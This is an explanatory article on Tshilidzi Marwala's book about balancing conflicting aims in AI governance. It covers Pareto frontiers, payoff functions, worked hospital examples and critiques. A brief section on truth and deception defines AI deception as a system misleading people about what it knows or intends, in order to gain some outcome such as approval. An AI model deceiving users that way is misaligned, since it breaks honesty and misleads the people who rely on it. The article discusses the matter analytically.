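# Tshilidzi Marwala's The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence

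## What is the book, and how has it been received?

*The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is a book by Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and heads the United Nations University. The book is about AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Marwala argues that governing AI is hard largely because the aims of governance, though all worthwhile, conflict with one another, and he uses a method from economics to choose among them. Springer published the book in November 2024, with 15 chapters and 243 pages.

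Marwala came to governance from engineering. His first degree was in mechanical engineering, and his Cambridge doctorate, completed in 2000, used neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to identify faults from vibration data. From 2018 to February 2023 he ran the University of Johannesburg, where he made a course in AI compulsory for every student. In March 2023 he became Rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution in Tokyo, and he also holds the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General. The book reflects both careers. Most of its chapters contain a formula, and one near the end is about the balance between global and local rules for AI.

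### The thesis

According to Marwala, much of existing AI governance deals with qualities such as efficiency, accountability, transparency, security, fairness and privacy, but leaves open what to do when two of them conflict. He calls reconciling them the balancing problem. He proposes that designers and regulators look for the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving on one aim means doing worse on another, and choose from it.

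Marwala's first example is an AI system that helps to diagnose disease. It has to keep patients' information confidential, but it also needs thorough data about them, because fuller data can make the diagnosis more accurate. A hospital that gives the system very little data to protect privacy may miss an illness, but if it gives the system everything, a leak would expose far more. Both aims are legitimate, and often the same patient has a stake in both. His second example is the recommendation system that picks what people see online. The better it suits each person's taste, the greater the danger that it isolates people in groups with narrow views or shows them falsehoods.

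Marwala traces such conflicts to two sources. The first is that engineers build AI systems to optimise specific goals, while developers, regulators and users want several things from them at once. The second is that these groups have different priorities. A developer may care most about precision, a regulator about safety and impartiality, and a user about privacy and a service that suits them. This disagreement is a problem for any method meant to produce a single answer, since two people can accept the same facts about a diagnostic system and still want different versions of it.

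Marwala leaves the scope of the term "balancing problem" somewhat unclear. In its broadest sense, it is the task of harmonising AI's capabilities with "human values, ethical issues, and societal requirements", which would cover most of AI ethics. His method can address only the narrower sense, in which aims conflict. He supports the broad definition by citing nine works, all of which he wrote or co-wrote, so he presents the idea more as a continuation of his earlier research than as a reply to other scholars of governance.

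### How the book is built

The opening chapter sets out the method, and each later chapter applies it to two alternatives, or occasionally three or four.

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 1 | 1–16 | The balancing problem, the Pareto frontier and a model for applying it |
| Trade-offs in AI systems and computing | 2–11 | 17–188 | Memorisation and thinking; fast and slow thinking; opportunity and risk; transparency and truth; truth and deception; synthetic and authentic data; avoidable and unavoidable bias; two kinds of processor; digital and quantum computing; computing inside a device, near it or in the cloud |
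| Regulation | 12–14 | 189–236 | Policies and standards against laws and regulations; self-regulation against government regulation; globalisation against localisation |
| Conclusion | 15 | 237–240 | AI governance as a "multi-body balancing problem" |

Only three chapters, about a fifth of the book, cover who should make rules and of what kind, which is unusual for a book with "governance" in its title. The ten chapters on AI systems and computing fill more than two thirds of it. Some of these are about choices between technologies, such as the central processing unit and the graphics processing unit, where the conflict between values is harder to see. Some conflicts that Marwala names don't get a chapter. He introduces the whole problem with the example of transparency against security, which Springer's description also mentions, but no chapter has that pair as its title, and the nearest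 is on transparency against truth.

In most chapters, Marwala introduces the two sides, discusses how to balance them, and then gives a payoff function, a formula that scores an option by combining its weighted benefits and drawbacks. Twelve of the thirteen chapters between the introduction and the conclusion include such a formula. The exception is chapter 12, which compares policies, standards, laws and regulations in every possible pair and then all together. After the formula, he discusses applications in healthcare, conflict between states, and finance, always in that order. Nine of the ten chapters on AI systems and computing also have a governance section near the end.

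Marwala had worked in all three fields long before the book. The medical case in chapters 2 and 3 is pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, which he and two colleagues had tried to detect by computer in a 2007 paper. In chapters 4 to 8 it is epileptic activity in the brain, the subject of a 2006 paper he co-wrote. He also co-wrote books on modelling military conflict (2011) and on AI and economic theory (2017). This background helps to explain why war between states appears in every one of these chapters, including the one on processors, while hiring and policing, two common topics in the debate about AI and fairness, have no regular place. Repeating the cases makes the chapters easy to compare, but the cases reflect one researcher's experience and are not necessarily where the aims of AI governance conflict most.

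The conclusion has to bring the separate balances together, and readers would look there for help with a system that raises several at once, such as a diagnostic tool that may involve confidentiality, accuracy, transparency and bias. Marwala gives this "multi-body" problem very little space. The chapter is four pages long, including references, and the sections that state the problem, present a framework for it and offer examples all begin on the same page.

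### Sources, and the use of Gemini

Springer offers the preface, the table of contents, the list of acronyms and symbols, and pages 1 to 8 free of charge. The rest is available only to buyers and subscribing libraries, and the Munich bookseller BGB Online lists the hardback at €213.99. Readers without access can consult the chapter abstracts and what Marwala wrote or said elsewhere on the same themes. His other work includes *Framework for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy brief for the United Nations University; *Challenging but Necessary* (2024), an article on the balancing problem in the magazine *Forbes Africa*; and *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), a speech to a conference on electronic governance. These are good evidence of Marwala's views but not of how he works out a particular formula.

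In his acknowledgements, Marwala writes, "I prepared this book using Google Gemini to search for information." Gemini is Google's family of AI models. He mentions using it for searching but not for drafting, and he doesn't say there which chapters it was used for or how anyone checked the results. This matters because models of that generation could produce false statements and invented references in fluent prose. He also thanks a proofreader and research assistants who collected data and examined patterns. Marwala deserves credit for the disclosure, and every chapter has its own list of references, so readers can trace factual claims to the works cited. Some checking is sensible in any case, because the list of acronyms expands GPUs as "general processing units", though the preface has the correct "graphics processing unit". Human authors make such mistakes too, and nothing connects this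 one with Gemini.

Marwala signed the preface in June 2024 and the acknowledgements in August, so the book describes AI as it stood in mid-2024.

### Citations and reviews

The University of Johannesburg classes *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as peer-reviewed. The scholarly response has been small so far. The university's page for the book showed 8 citations in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, on 6 March 2026 and 10 on 16 April.

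The book has received ten citations in seventeen months, which means that some researchers have noticed it. Searches in December 2026 identified none of the citing works, so it is unknown whether they apply the book's method, dispute it or merely list the book among other titles on AI governance. The count also doesn't separate Marwala's own later publications from other people's, and he cites himself freely. The same searches, which covered the web, preprints and the medical database PubMed, found no scholarly review. The publisher wrote the flattering summary that appears on library and bookshop pages and promises "cutting-edge research".

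Marwala's vocabulary has spread a little, though not far beyond his colleagues. Mpedi and Mutambara (2025) open a July 2025 newspaper article, *The case for a special commission on the 4IR and law reform*, with four of the book's trade-offs: opportunity and risk, security and transparency, globalisation and localisation, and self-regulation and government control. ("4IR" stands for the fourth industrial revolution, a common name in South Africa for the changes that AI and related technologies bring.) They argue that South Africa needs a special commission to keep its law up to date with technology, but do not name the book. Letlhokwa George Mpedi succeeded Marwala as head of the University of Johannesburg and has written with him, so the resemblance is better evidence of colleagues sharing a vocabulary than of independent uptake.

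Not everyone accepts the book's premise. *Responsible AI* (2026) argues against treating responsible AI as a problem of optimising trade-offs, and blames that habit for the gap between the principles organisations adopt and what they do in practice. It proposes that they instead manage the relation between getting value from AI and using it responsibly as a paradox, which in management theory means a lasting tension between two demands that depend on each other. On this view, a company that picks a point between value and responsibility and considers the matter closed makes the tension worse. The paper is criticising a general way of thinking, of which Marwala's book is one instance. The objection would apply most strongly to a balance that someone strikes once and then leaves alone, whereas Marwala calls for continual review as new data arrive and the AI system changes. It still applies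 to his starting point, since he looks for the best available compromise between aims and the paper doubts that a compromise is the right thing to look for.

### The 2026 book

Marwala has since published a longer work with a similar title, *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Elsevier, 2026). The publisher's page lists two publication dates, 30 January and 12 February. The book has 32 chapters in six sections and is 410 pages long, according to the University of Johannesburg's page about it. Elsevier aims it at researchers in computer science and AI and at people who work in IT management and public policy.

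Marwala organised the 2024 book around conflicts and the 2026 book around what has to be governed: values, data, algorithms, computing, applications and finally governance itself, which covers human behaviour, mechanisms, policy, standards and laws. Several topics from the 2024 book return, including algorithmic deception, synthetic data, and avoidable and unavoidable bias. The energy and water that processors consume shared one section in 2024 and now have a chapter each. Health, finance and conflict, previously the recurring examples, also have their own chapters. The 2026 book adds chapters on inclusion, the flow of data across borders, and the selection, design, training and testing of algorithms. Pareto optimality, which opens the 2024 book, is now the topic of chapter 7.

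Readers who look up the older book online may find the contents of the newer one. The German bookseller Sack lists six headings under the 2024 title, from "AI Value" to "AI Governance", that match the six sections of the Elsevier volume and nothing in the Springer table of contents.

Marwala has since given balancing a smaller role. In the 2024 book, he expects a method for finding trade-offs to guide the design and use of AI from the start. In a July 2026 article on the United Nations University's site, *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, he described balance as one of three layers. Law sets minimum standards and determines who is liable, governance supplies the procedures and oversight meant to prevent harm, and balance requires decision-makers to face the tensions between aims. He added that recognising a trade-off is not enough to resolve it.

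## How does the book propose to find a balance?

Marwala takes his method from Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A change in how people share resources is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When no such change is possible, the distribution is Pareto efficient, or Pareto optimal, and one person can gain only if another loses.

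Marwala mostly applies the idea to aims instead of people. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system stores patients' home addresses but doesn't use them. Deleting the addresses improves privacy without reducing accuracy, so it is a Pareto improvement. Once the hospital has deleted everything the system doesn't need, it can protect privacy further only by removing data that helps with diagnosis. It has then reached the Pareto frontier, where no Pareto improvements are left. On a graph with one aim on each axis, the frontier is the outer edge of what the hospital can achieve.

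Marwala knew this way of thinking from engineering. In *'Greatest Good' Exists Not at the Extremes*, a February 2024 article on the United Nations University's site, he recalls that in 1998 he and Stephan Heyns developed a framework for decisions with many goals, to improve aerospace structures.

Many options can be Pareto optimal at once, including very lopsided ones. The economist John Quiggin complained in *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that the word "optimal" misleadingly suggests a single best outcome. Marwala's article is also confusing, since he expects the ideal mix of local and global economies to lie "inside the Pareto boundary", where someone could still be made better off without making anyone else worse off. He probably means a point on the boundary between its two ends, but Pareto's criterion doesn't favour the middle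 over the ends.

### The ten steps

In section 1.5 of the book, Marwala turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Set the goals. List the good values (G) that the AI system should have, such as efficiency, precision and accessibility, and its negative consequences (B), such as bias, lost privacy and unemployment.
2. Choose indicators that put a number on each item. Marwala suggests the share of correct predictions for accuracy, and the frequency of data breaches or complaints for privacy.
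3. Gather data on how the AI systems now in use score on each indicator.
4. Look for Pareto improvements, which Marwala describes here as changes that raise at least one good value without worsening any negative consequence. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, make sure that the gain does not cause an "unacceptable detriment" on the other side.
5. Make the changes, starting with those that add most to the good values and do least harm.
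6. Measure everything again, and keep repeating steps 4 and 5.
7. In complicated cases, use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, usually by weighting them.
8. Check that the changes comply with ethical norms and the law.
9. Ask users, developers, ethicists and the public how the system affects them, and revise the goals and indicators in response.
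10. Record the procedure, the choices and the reasons for them.

Most of this is sensible project management. Step 4 introduces Pareto, but its wording is looser than the standard definition because it rules out only worse negative consequences, not the loss of another good value. A change that made a system more precise but less accessible would pass. The order of the steps is also odd in one place, since a hospital that followed the list literally would put a change into effect at step 5 and find out at step 8 whether it was legal. Marwala intends the procedure to be repeated, which helps with most mistakes, but a legal check is more useful before the change is made.

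### Accuracy and transparency in medicine

Marwala illustrates the steps with medical AI. Systems that diagnose disease and suggest treatments can be very precise, but doctors and patients often can't see how the systems reach their conclusions. He treats accuracy as the good value and the lack of transparency as the negative consequence. He suggests measuring accuracy by the percentage of correct diagnoses and how well patients do, and transparency by how well healthcare professionals understand the system's judgements and how satisfied patients are with the explanations.

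Once the hospital has figures for its current systems, it looks for ways to make them more transparent without making them less accurate. Marwala recommends explainable AI, a group of techniques that give people some insight into how a model reached a decision. The hospital should favour techniques that add a lot of transparency with the smallest loss of accuracy. This plan is reasonable, but it doesn't match his wording of step 4, which calls for more of a good value with no extra harm. Here the hospital reduces a harm and tries to maintain the good value. Both kinds of change are Pareto improvements under the usual definition.

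Marwala allows a small drop in accuracy but, in the next sentence, rules out any sacrifice in patient care. These positions are consistent only if accuracy and care are different things. They may well be, since a doctor who understands a slightly less accurate system can catch some of its mistakes. But then the hospital should measure patients' outcomes separately from accuracy, whereas Marwala counts them as a sign of accuracy. His measure of patient satisfaction also has a weakness, because patients can be satisfied with an explanation that is clear but wrong.

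Marwala returned to this conflict in *The Algorithmic Problem in Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a January 2025 article for the United Nations University that compares deep learning with fuzzy logic. Deep learning uses large neural networks and predicts well, but it is hard to interpret. Fuzzy logic is easier to explain because its rules resemble human reasoning, though it predicts less well. A hospital choosing between them has to trade accuracy against ease of explanation, and Pareto's criterion alone won't settle that choice.

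### An example with numbers

The following example uses made-up numbers and is not from the book. A hospital is choosing among five diagnostic systems. It knows how often each one is right and what share of its clinicians understand the explanations. (The letters A to E are only names for the systems and have nothing to do with Marwala's B for negative consequences.)

| System | Accuracy (%) | Clinicians who understand (%) | On the frontier? | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.95 on accuracy |
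|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | No, B is better on both | 65 | 87.5 |
| B | 92 | 55 | Yes | 73.5 | 90.15 |
| C | 88 | 80 | Yes | 84 | 87.6 |
| D | 95 | 30 | Yes | 62.5 | 91.75 |
| E | 87 | 70 | No, C is better on both | 78.5 | 86.15 |

The hospital can drop A and E without deciding how much accuracy matters compared with understanding. That helps, and people with opposite priorities should be able to agree on it. But B, C and D are all on the frontier, and the choice among them depends on the weights. C is best with equal weights, and D is best with a weight of 0.95 on accuracy. B is best only if the weight on accuracy is between about 0.86 and 0.89.

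Equal weights can still favor one measure over the other. The five systems differ by 8 points in accuracy and by 50 in understanding, so understanding dominates the score. If the hospital rescales both measures so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, equal weights produce a tie between B and C, even though the hospital's priorities have not changed.

A weighted average can also miss a compromise. If 50% of clinicians understood system B rather than 55%, B would still be on the frontier, but no pair of weights would select it because either C or D would always score higher. So a hospital that wants a middle option may need a different way of choosing.

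The frontier can also move. If a developer offered a new system with 94% accuracy that 82% of clinicians understood, it would beat B and C outright, leaving only D as an alternative. This is the best argument for the repeated measurement in step 6, because a trade-off that looks unavoidable may only reflect the systems on sale that year. In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 article for the United Nations University, Marwala again described fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight as aims that often conflict, and called for continuous monitoring and revision.

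### Payoff functions

A payoff function does the weighing in a single formula. For the hospital, it could be

U(x) = α × accuracy(x) + β × understanding(x)

where x is the system under consideration, and α and β are the weights. With equal weights, system C gets 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 80 = 84. If the hospital also cared about cost, it could add a third term with a minus sign. This formula, too, is an illustration and not one of Marwala's.

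Marwala's list of symbols defines the terms in his own functions. U is the payoff, which he also calls utility or reward, and x is the "choice configuration", or option. The Greek letters α, β, γ, λ and ω are weights, but the list gives no numbers for them. Other symbols stand for quantities that a function might combine, such as T for transparency, Tr for truth, Ri for risk and D for negative consequences. Some letters have several meanings. S, for example, can stand for security, self-regulation or the advantages of slow thinking. Each of the two kinds of processor he compares has separate symbols for performance, cost, scalability, and energy and water consumption. Any formula that added these together would need weights to convert money, electricity and water into one unit, and the result would depend heavily on those weights.

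Such a formula is useful because people have to state their priorities to use it. Anyone who dislikes the hospital's weights can try others and see whether the answer changes. Sometimes it won't change, as when a clinician who gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and one who gives it 0.8 would both choose system C, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Marwala would get more out of payoff functions by using them to find out which disagreements matter than by using them to calculate the right balance.

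### Where the weights and limits come from

In step 4, Marwala rules out any "unacceptable" loss and uses Pareto efficiency to decide which losses are acceptable, but that test can't decide between two systems on the frontier. Suppose the hospital uses system B and is thinking of changing to C. The share of clinicians who understand the explanations would rise from 55% to 80%, but there would be 40 more wrong diagnoses for every thousand patients. Both systems are Pareto efficient, so the hospital needs a separate limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 90%, and has to get it from medical judgement, ethics or law.

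Marwala has recognised the gap elsewhere. In the United Nations University article of February 2024, he writes that the best point between the benefits and risks of AI "depends on the values we adopt". In the January 2025 article, he says that the challenge for governance is to determine acceptable thresholds for accuracy, fairness and risk. He asks whether 95% confidence in a diagnosis is enough for a clinical decision, but leaves the question open. *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, which he wrote for the United Nations University in March 2026, offers a partial answer by suggesting that developers could propose safety limits and let regulators pick the most cautious. Regulators would then set the threshold by their own authority rather than derive it from Pareto's criterion.

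People also disagree about the weights. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied how 1,649 US adults choose between safety, honesty, autonomy, helpfulness and equity. In one scenario, a user who has had a bad day wants help with a resignation letter, and the AI can either write it immediately or first go through the user's savings and job prospects. Safety was the top value for 33% of participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. When averaged across participants, however, four of the five values had almost the same weight. A regulator who put those averages into a payoff function would get a formula that looked balanced but hid most of the disagreement. The scenarios were about AI assistants, so the percentages don't apply to diagnostic systems, but there is little reason to expect more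 agreement in medicine.

### Fairness and utilitarianism

The book gives two incompatible accounts of whether Pareto efficiency includes fairness. In section 1.2, Marwala says that Pareto efficiency does not take fairness into account unless somebody adds it as a goal, a constraint or both. In section 1.4, he says that Pareto optimality improves on utilitarianism "by incorporating fairness".

Utilitarianism is the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so it can justify a serious loss for a few people if many others gain enough. Marwala brings in Pareto to prevent this, so that AI does not benefit some groups at the expense of others. A rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would protect everyone from losing, including people who are already advantaged. It would therefore preserve any unfairness that could be reduced only at their expense. For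 example, if a diagnostic system works better for men than for women, and the only way to narrow the gap makes it slightly worse for men, the rule would forbid the change.

Section 1.2 is right. *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, a 2023 article, reports that a reviewer insisted the principle is about efficiency, not equitable allocation. Marwala makes a similar point in his February 2024 article, noting that a polluting factory can be Pareto efficient while damaging the surrounding community.

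The shift from people to aims makes the problem worse. A hospital's system might be right for 89% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 79% of everyone else, giving an overall accuracy of 88%. A new version scores 92% and 72%, or 90% overall. If the hospital tracks only overall accuracy and transparency, and transparency stays the same, the new version is a Pareto improvement, even though the smaller group is clearly worse off. Marwala's remedy in section 1.2 would catch this, but only if the hospital thought at step 1 to track the gap between the groups, which grows from 10 points to 20.

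Marwala presents utilitarianism and Pareto efficiency as principles that need balancing against each other. For this he recommends ethical development, regulatory oversight, a say for diverse stakeholders and continuous monitoring. These are good practices, but they don't settle what a regulator should do when the greatest total benefit requires a loss for someone. The two principles can also work together in a different way. A regulator can use Pareto's criterion to remove the wasteful options, then use utilitarianism to choose among the rest, giving everyone's well-being the same weight. This works because any change that benefits some people and harms nobody increases total well-being, so the option with the highest total is always on the Pareto frontier.

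### Values without a common scale

A payoff function assumes that accuracy and transparency are commensurable, or measurable on the same scale. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers can't take this for granted. In their view, mathematics alone can't make two values commensurable, and the people the system affects have to deliberate about it before developers can trade one value against the other.

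Dobbe and colleagues build on the philosopher Ruth Chang's concept of parity. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree but are so different in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls a decision between them a hard choice. She was thinking of one person making a decision, while Dobbe and colleagues apply the concept to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. In one of their cases, which is very close to Marwala's, a deep learning model may perform better, but the need to explain its decisions may lead developers to choose a simpler model that is easier to hold to account.

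The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out in *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. A hospital board could be similarly undecided between systems C and D, and remain so after D became a tenth of a point more accurate. A payoff function can't represent this indecision because it gives each system a number, so if C and D were tied, the extra tenth of a point would break the tie.

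Mitic and colleagues' data may contain something similar. They presented every choice twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and participants changed their choice about a fifth of the time. Those decisions also took them nine seconds longer. The researchers interpret this as indifference, but it could equally be parity. Only a test with slightly improved options would help to tell the two apart.

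Not all philosophers accept the argument. As Andersson and Hsieh explain, some think the options do have a ranking but people don't know enough to see it. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is a vague expression with borderline cases, like "bald". If either is right, a payoff function is less mistaken in principle, but the board still doesn't know which weights to use.

The objection also doesn't affect part of Marwala's method, since system B beats system A on both accuracy and understanding whether or not the two share a scale. It does apply to the weights, but steps 7 to 9 offer him a reply. Multi-criteria decision analysis includes methods that compare options in pairs and can leave two of them unranked. The ethical and legal check can turn some values into requirements instead of weighing them. For example, if the law required that most clinicians understand the system,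 the hospital would have to reject D however accurate it was. And because stakeholders can change the goals and indicators at step 9, Marwala can treat the weights as a record of what people have decided so far, without claiming that they measure a rate of exchange that already existed.

This reply justifies keeping the procedure, but it doesn't rescue the idea that the procedure finds the right balance by calculation. Marwala himself has moved toward this view. In *Rational Opacity*, a May 2026 article for the United Nations University, he writes that AI must stay anchored in values that "cannot be reduced to the so-called loss function", the formula that measures a model's errors. He adds that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

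Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected by a system to help define the problem before anyone builds it, and they want channels for dissent as well as feedback. If the disagreement persists, they say, not building the system should remain an option. Marwala's procedure, by contrast, starts from AI systems already in use, consults the public at the ninth step, and has no step that could end in a decision to do without one.

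## Which trade-offs does the book find inside AI systems?

Marwala applies his method to AI systems and computing in chapters 2 to 11, and it suits some of his pairs much better than others. Two aims form a real trade-off if both are worth having and, once the easy improvements have been made, more of one means less of the other. Transparency and security sometimes meet that test, but truth and deception don't, because only truth is an aim. Marwala's article in the August–September 2024 issue of *Forbes Africa* comes closest to a short summary of these chapters. It names three of the pairs: opportunity and risk, memorisation and thinking, and security and transparency.

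### Opportunity and risk

In *Forbes Africa*, Marwala calls AI a gateway to economic growth, better healthcare and new technology. He also warns that it could perpetuate biases, invade privacy and make decisions nobody can understand. He recommends encouraging innovation while enforcing ethical frameworks and regulation. Few people would object to this advice, but it doesn't specify how much innovation a regulator should give up for a given gain in safety.

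In chapter 4, Marwala brings in prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. A central idea is loss aversion, which the reference publisher EBSCO summarises as feeling the pain of a loss more intensely than the pleasure of an equal gain.

A payoff function that weights losses more heavily than gains can favor or reject the same tool depending on whether it is already in use. In a made-up example, a new diagnostic tool would catch 15 illnesses a year that a hospital's doctors miss, but miss 10 that they catch, for a net gain of 5. A regulator who counts every loss double scores the tool at 15 − 20 = −5 and rejects it. If the hospital already used the tool, the same regulator would count its withdrawal as 10 gains and 15 losses, score that at 10 − 30 = −20, and keep the tool.

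A heavy weight on risk may therefore reflect a bias towards the status quo, or a considered view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The formula is the same in both cases, so the regulator has to give the reason for the weight as well as the number. Asking an AI system for advice may not remove the bias, since Payne (2025) reports in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* that prospect theory emerges in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

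Opportunity and risk conflict over timing. Longer testing delays the benefits, while an early release exposes people to more errors. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported Marwala as saying that governments face a balancing problem between progress and risk if they regulate which algorithms companies may use. For instance, a ban on models that nobody can interpret could rule out some of the most accurate ones.

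### Transparency, accuracy and truth

Chapter 5 is about transparency and truth, which don't obviously conflict. A system can have one without the other, and openness often helps people spot falsehoods. The conflict is clearer if "truth" means accurate prediction. In a United Nations University brief, *Avoidable and Unavoidable Algorithmic Bias* (2024), Marwala writes that with current AI, more accurate algorithms are less transparent, and that resolving this may take a technological breakthrough.

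That does not always hold, because a badly trained neural network can be both opaque and inaccurate. Opacity can also make a system harder to improve. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports the view that opaque models are more accurate, but also the warning that developers may find it harder to identify and analyse fixes for them.

Marwala has since suggested combining the two kinds of model, so that a complex one would identify risks and an interpretable one would explain them. In *From Black Box to Watchtower*, his article on forecasting war for the United Nations University (1 May 2026), he recommends rough sets, a technique that sorts cases into certain, possible and undetermined, together with fuzzy logic, which can express degrees such as "moderate instability". Both produce rules that a diplomat can read and challenge. This could give governments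 more transparency with little loss of accuracy, but only if the interpretable model reflects what the complex one is doing. Otherwise the diplomat gets an explanation of a different forecast, so governments should also measure how often the two models disagree.

A week later, in *Rational Opacity*, Marwala was less hopeful about understanding the most capable systems. He concedes that human institutions are opaque too, but argues that people can question and appeal a human judgement more easily than an algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day. He wants regulators to examine how a system reaches its decisions as well as whether the results are good. That would require audits that regulators have the skills to do, meaningful explanations for the people affected, and clear law on who is responsible for mistakes. Responsibility doesn't depend on full transparency, since a court can hold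 a lender liable for wrongfully refusing a loan even if no engineer can trace every step of the calculation.

### Transparency and security

Transparency seems to threaten security because outsiders who know more about a system may be able to attack it more easily. Hall and colleagues test that idea against long experience in computer security, where "security by obscurity" has become a term of criticism.

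In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy stole it. Users still have to keep the key secret, but security should not depend on hiding the design. Hall and colleagues support this principle mainly because attackers can still find hidden flaws and because secrecy can make developers overconfident. Openness also lets outsiders help find flaws. The US standards agency NIST, for example, runs competitions in which entrants must publish full descriptions of their cryptographic designs so that other researchers can try to break them. By contrast, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find their weaknesses.

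Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, but they accept that hiding how a well-protected system works may make an attack harder, since attackers must first work out the design. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open-source software becomes safer only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. Publishing a flaw immediately can help attackers before a repair is ready, so researchers often tell the developer privately and publish after a delay.

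AI makes the timing harder. Retraining a model may not remove a weakness as reliably as correcting a line of code, and a company can't recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Some details are also sensitive in themselves. If a bank published exactly which transactions its fraud detector flags, fraudsters would know what to avoid.

The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore real but narrower than it sounds, since much depends on what a developer discloses, to whom and when. Marwala's proposals in *From Black Box to Watchtower* fit this view. Independent international auditors would assess high-risk systems, and shared transparency standards would not require states to reveal sensitive capabilities. An auditor's inspection compromises security much less than full publication, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

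### Truth, deception and accuracy

The conflict in Marwala's sixth chapter is between truth and whatever deception is meant to achieve, though the chapter's title obscures this. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve "some outcome other than the truth". That outcome might be a sale, a user's approval or more time spent on a website. Nobody designing a medical system would look for the right mixture of truth and deception. A government at war may value deception for the sake of security, but then security is the aim to weigh against truth.

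Deception also differs from error. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board defines deception as an AI system misleading others about what it knows, intends or can do. Marwala was a member of the board when Tammik (2023) wrote *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*. Southern Voice, a network of think tanks, quotes the board's definition and contrasts deception with ordinary mistakes. Better data may correct an error, but a system that gains by misleading people needs a different goal or reward.

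Chapter 6 also has a section on truth and accuracy. Marwala explains the distinction in *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*, a July 2024 article for the United Nations University. Accuracy measures how closely predictions match a set of data or expected results. An AI system might correctly predict from hours worked and emails sent that an employee will be productive, yet miss that the person is close to burnout. Amazon's recruitment tool learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and marked down CVs with terms more common among women, so it reflected the company's past but misjudged women's ability.

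Marwala blames the confusion on mean squared error, a common measure used in training:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the correct value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and n is the number of cases. The measure scores an error by its distance from the correct value, whereas Marwala says that truth is discrete: he was born in the village of Duthuni or he wasn't. In his main example, he asked Google Gemini about his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala, and it described his own career under her name. This mistake needs another explanation, because language models learn mainly by predicting likely text, not by minimising mean squared error. In his January 2025 article on the algorithmic problem for the United Nations University, Marwala says that maximum likelihood, a method that favours the most probable outcomes, neglects rare information. That explains the mistake better, because information about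 his grandmother was much rarer in the data than information about him.

His claim that truth is discrete also has limits. It works for a birthplace, but in 2026 he recommends fuzzy logic because political tension comes in degrees. Accuracy is better understood as a measure that is supposed to track truth. The two don't have to compete, and his advice to check predictions against real outcomes, keep people involved and disclose a model's assumptions would improve both.

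Marwala returned to the subject in October 2025, after he asked a chatbot for famous Venda people, members of a South African ethnic group, and it wrongly included two men and left out President Cyril Ramaphosa. A practitioner replied in *Daily Maverick* with *Moving beyond misconceptions to embrace a new frontier* (2025), objecting that Marwala had not identified the model or said how many names it gave. The practitioner tried GPT-5 Pro with internet access, and it would not infer ethnicity where people had not stated it themselves. The criticism of Marwala's method is fair, but the new test didn't repeat his, because it asked about three named people instead of requesting a list. It also relied on the model checking sources, which is close to what Marwala recommends.

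### Avoidable and unavoidable bias

In the February 2024 brief, the closest text to chapter 8, Marwala calls bias avoidable if careful design, better data and inclusive development can reduce it. He calls it unavoidable when it is hard to eliminate because principles of fairness conflict, the data are complex or current technology is limited. The trade-off is between different kinds of fairness within unavoidable bias, not between avoidable and unavoidable bias.

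*Why AI Governance Must Be Built on the Mathematics of Learning*, a November 2025 article for the United Nations University, gives the example of COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Marwala says that no model can meet every criterion of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. The following made-up figures show why. In both groups, the algorithm identifies 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

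| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The algorithm treats the groups equally on the first two measures, but someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Equalising that risk would make the groups unequal on at least one of the other measures. The only exception, which Marwala's statement omits, is a perfect predictor. The rates may also be skewed, because courts usually learn about reoffending through arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more readily.

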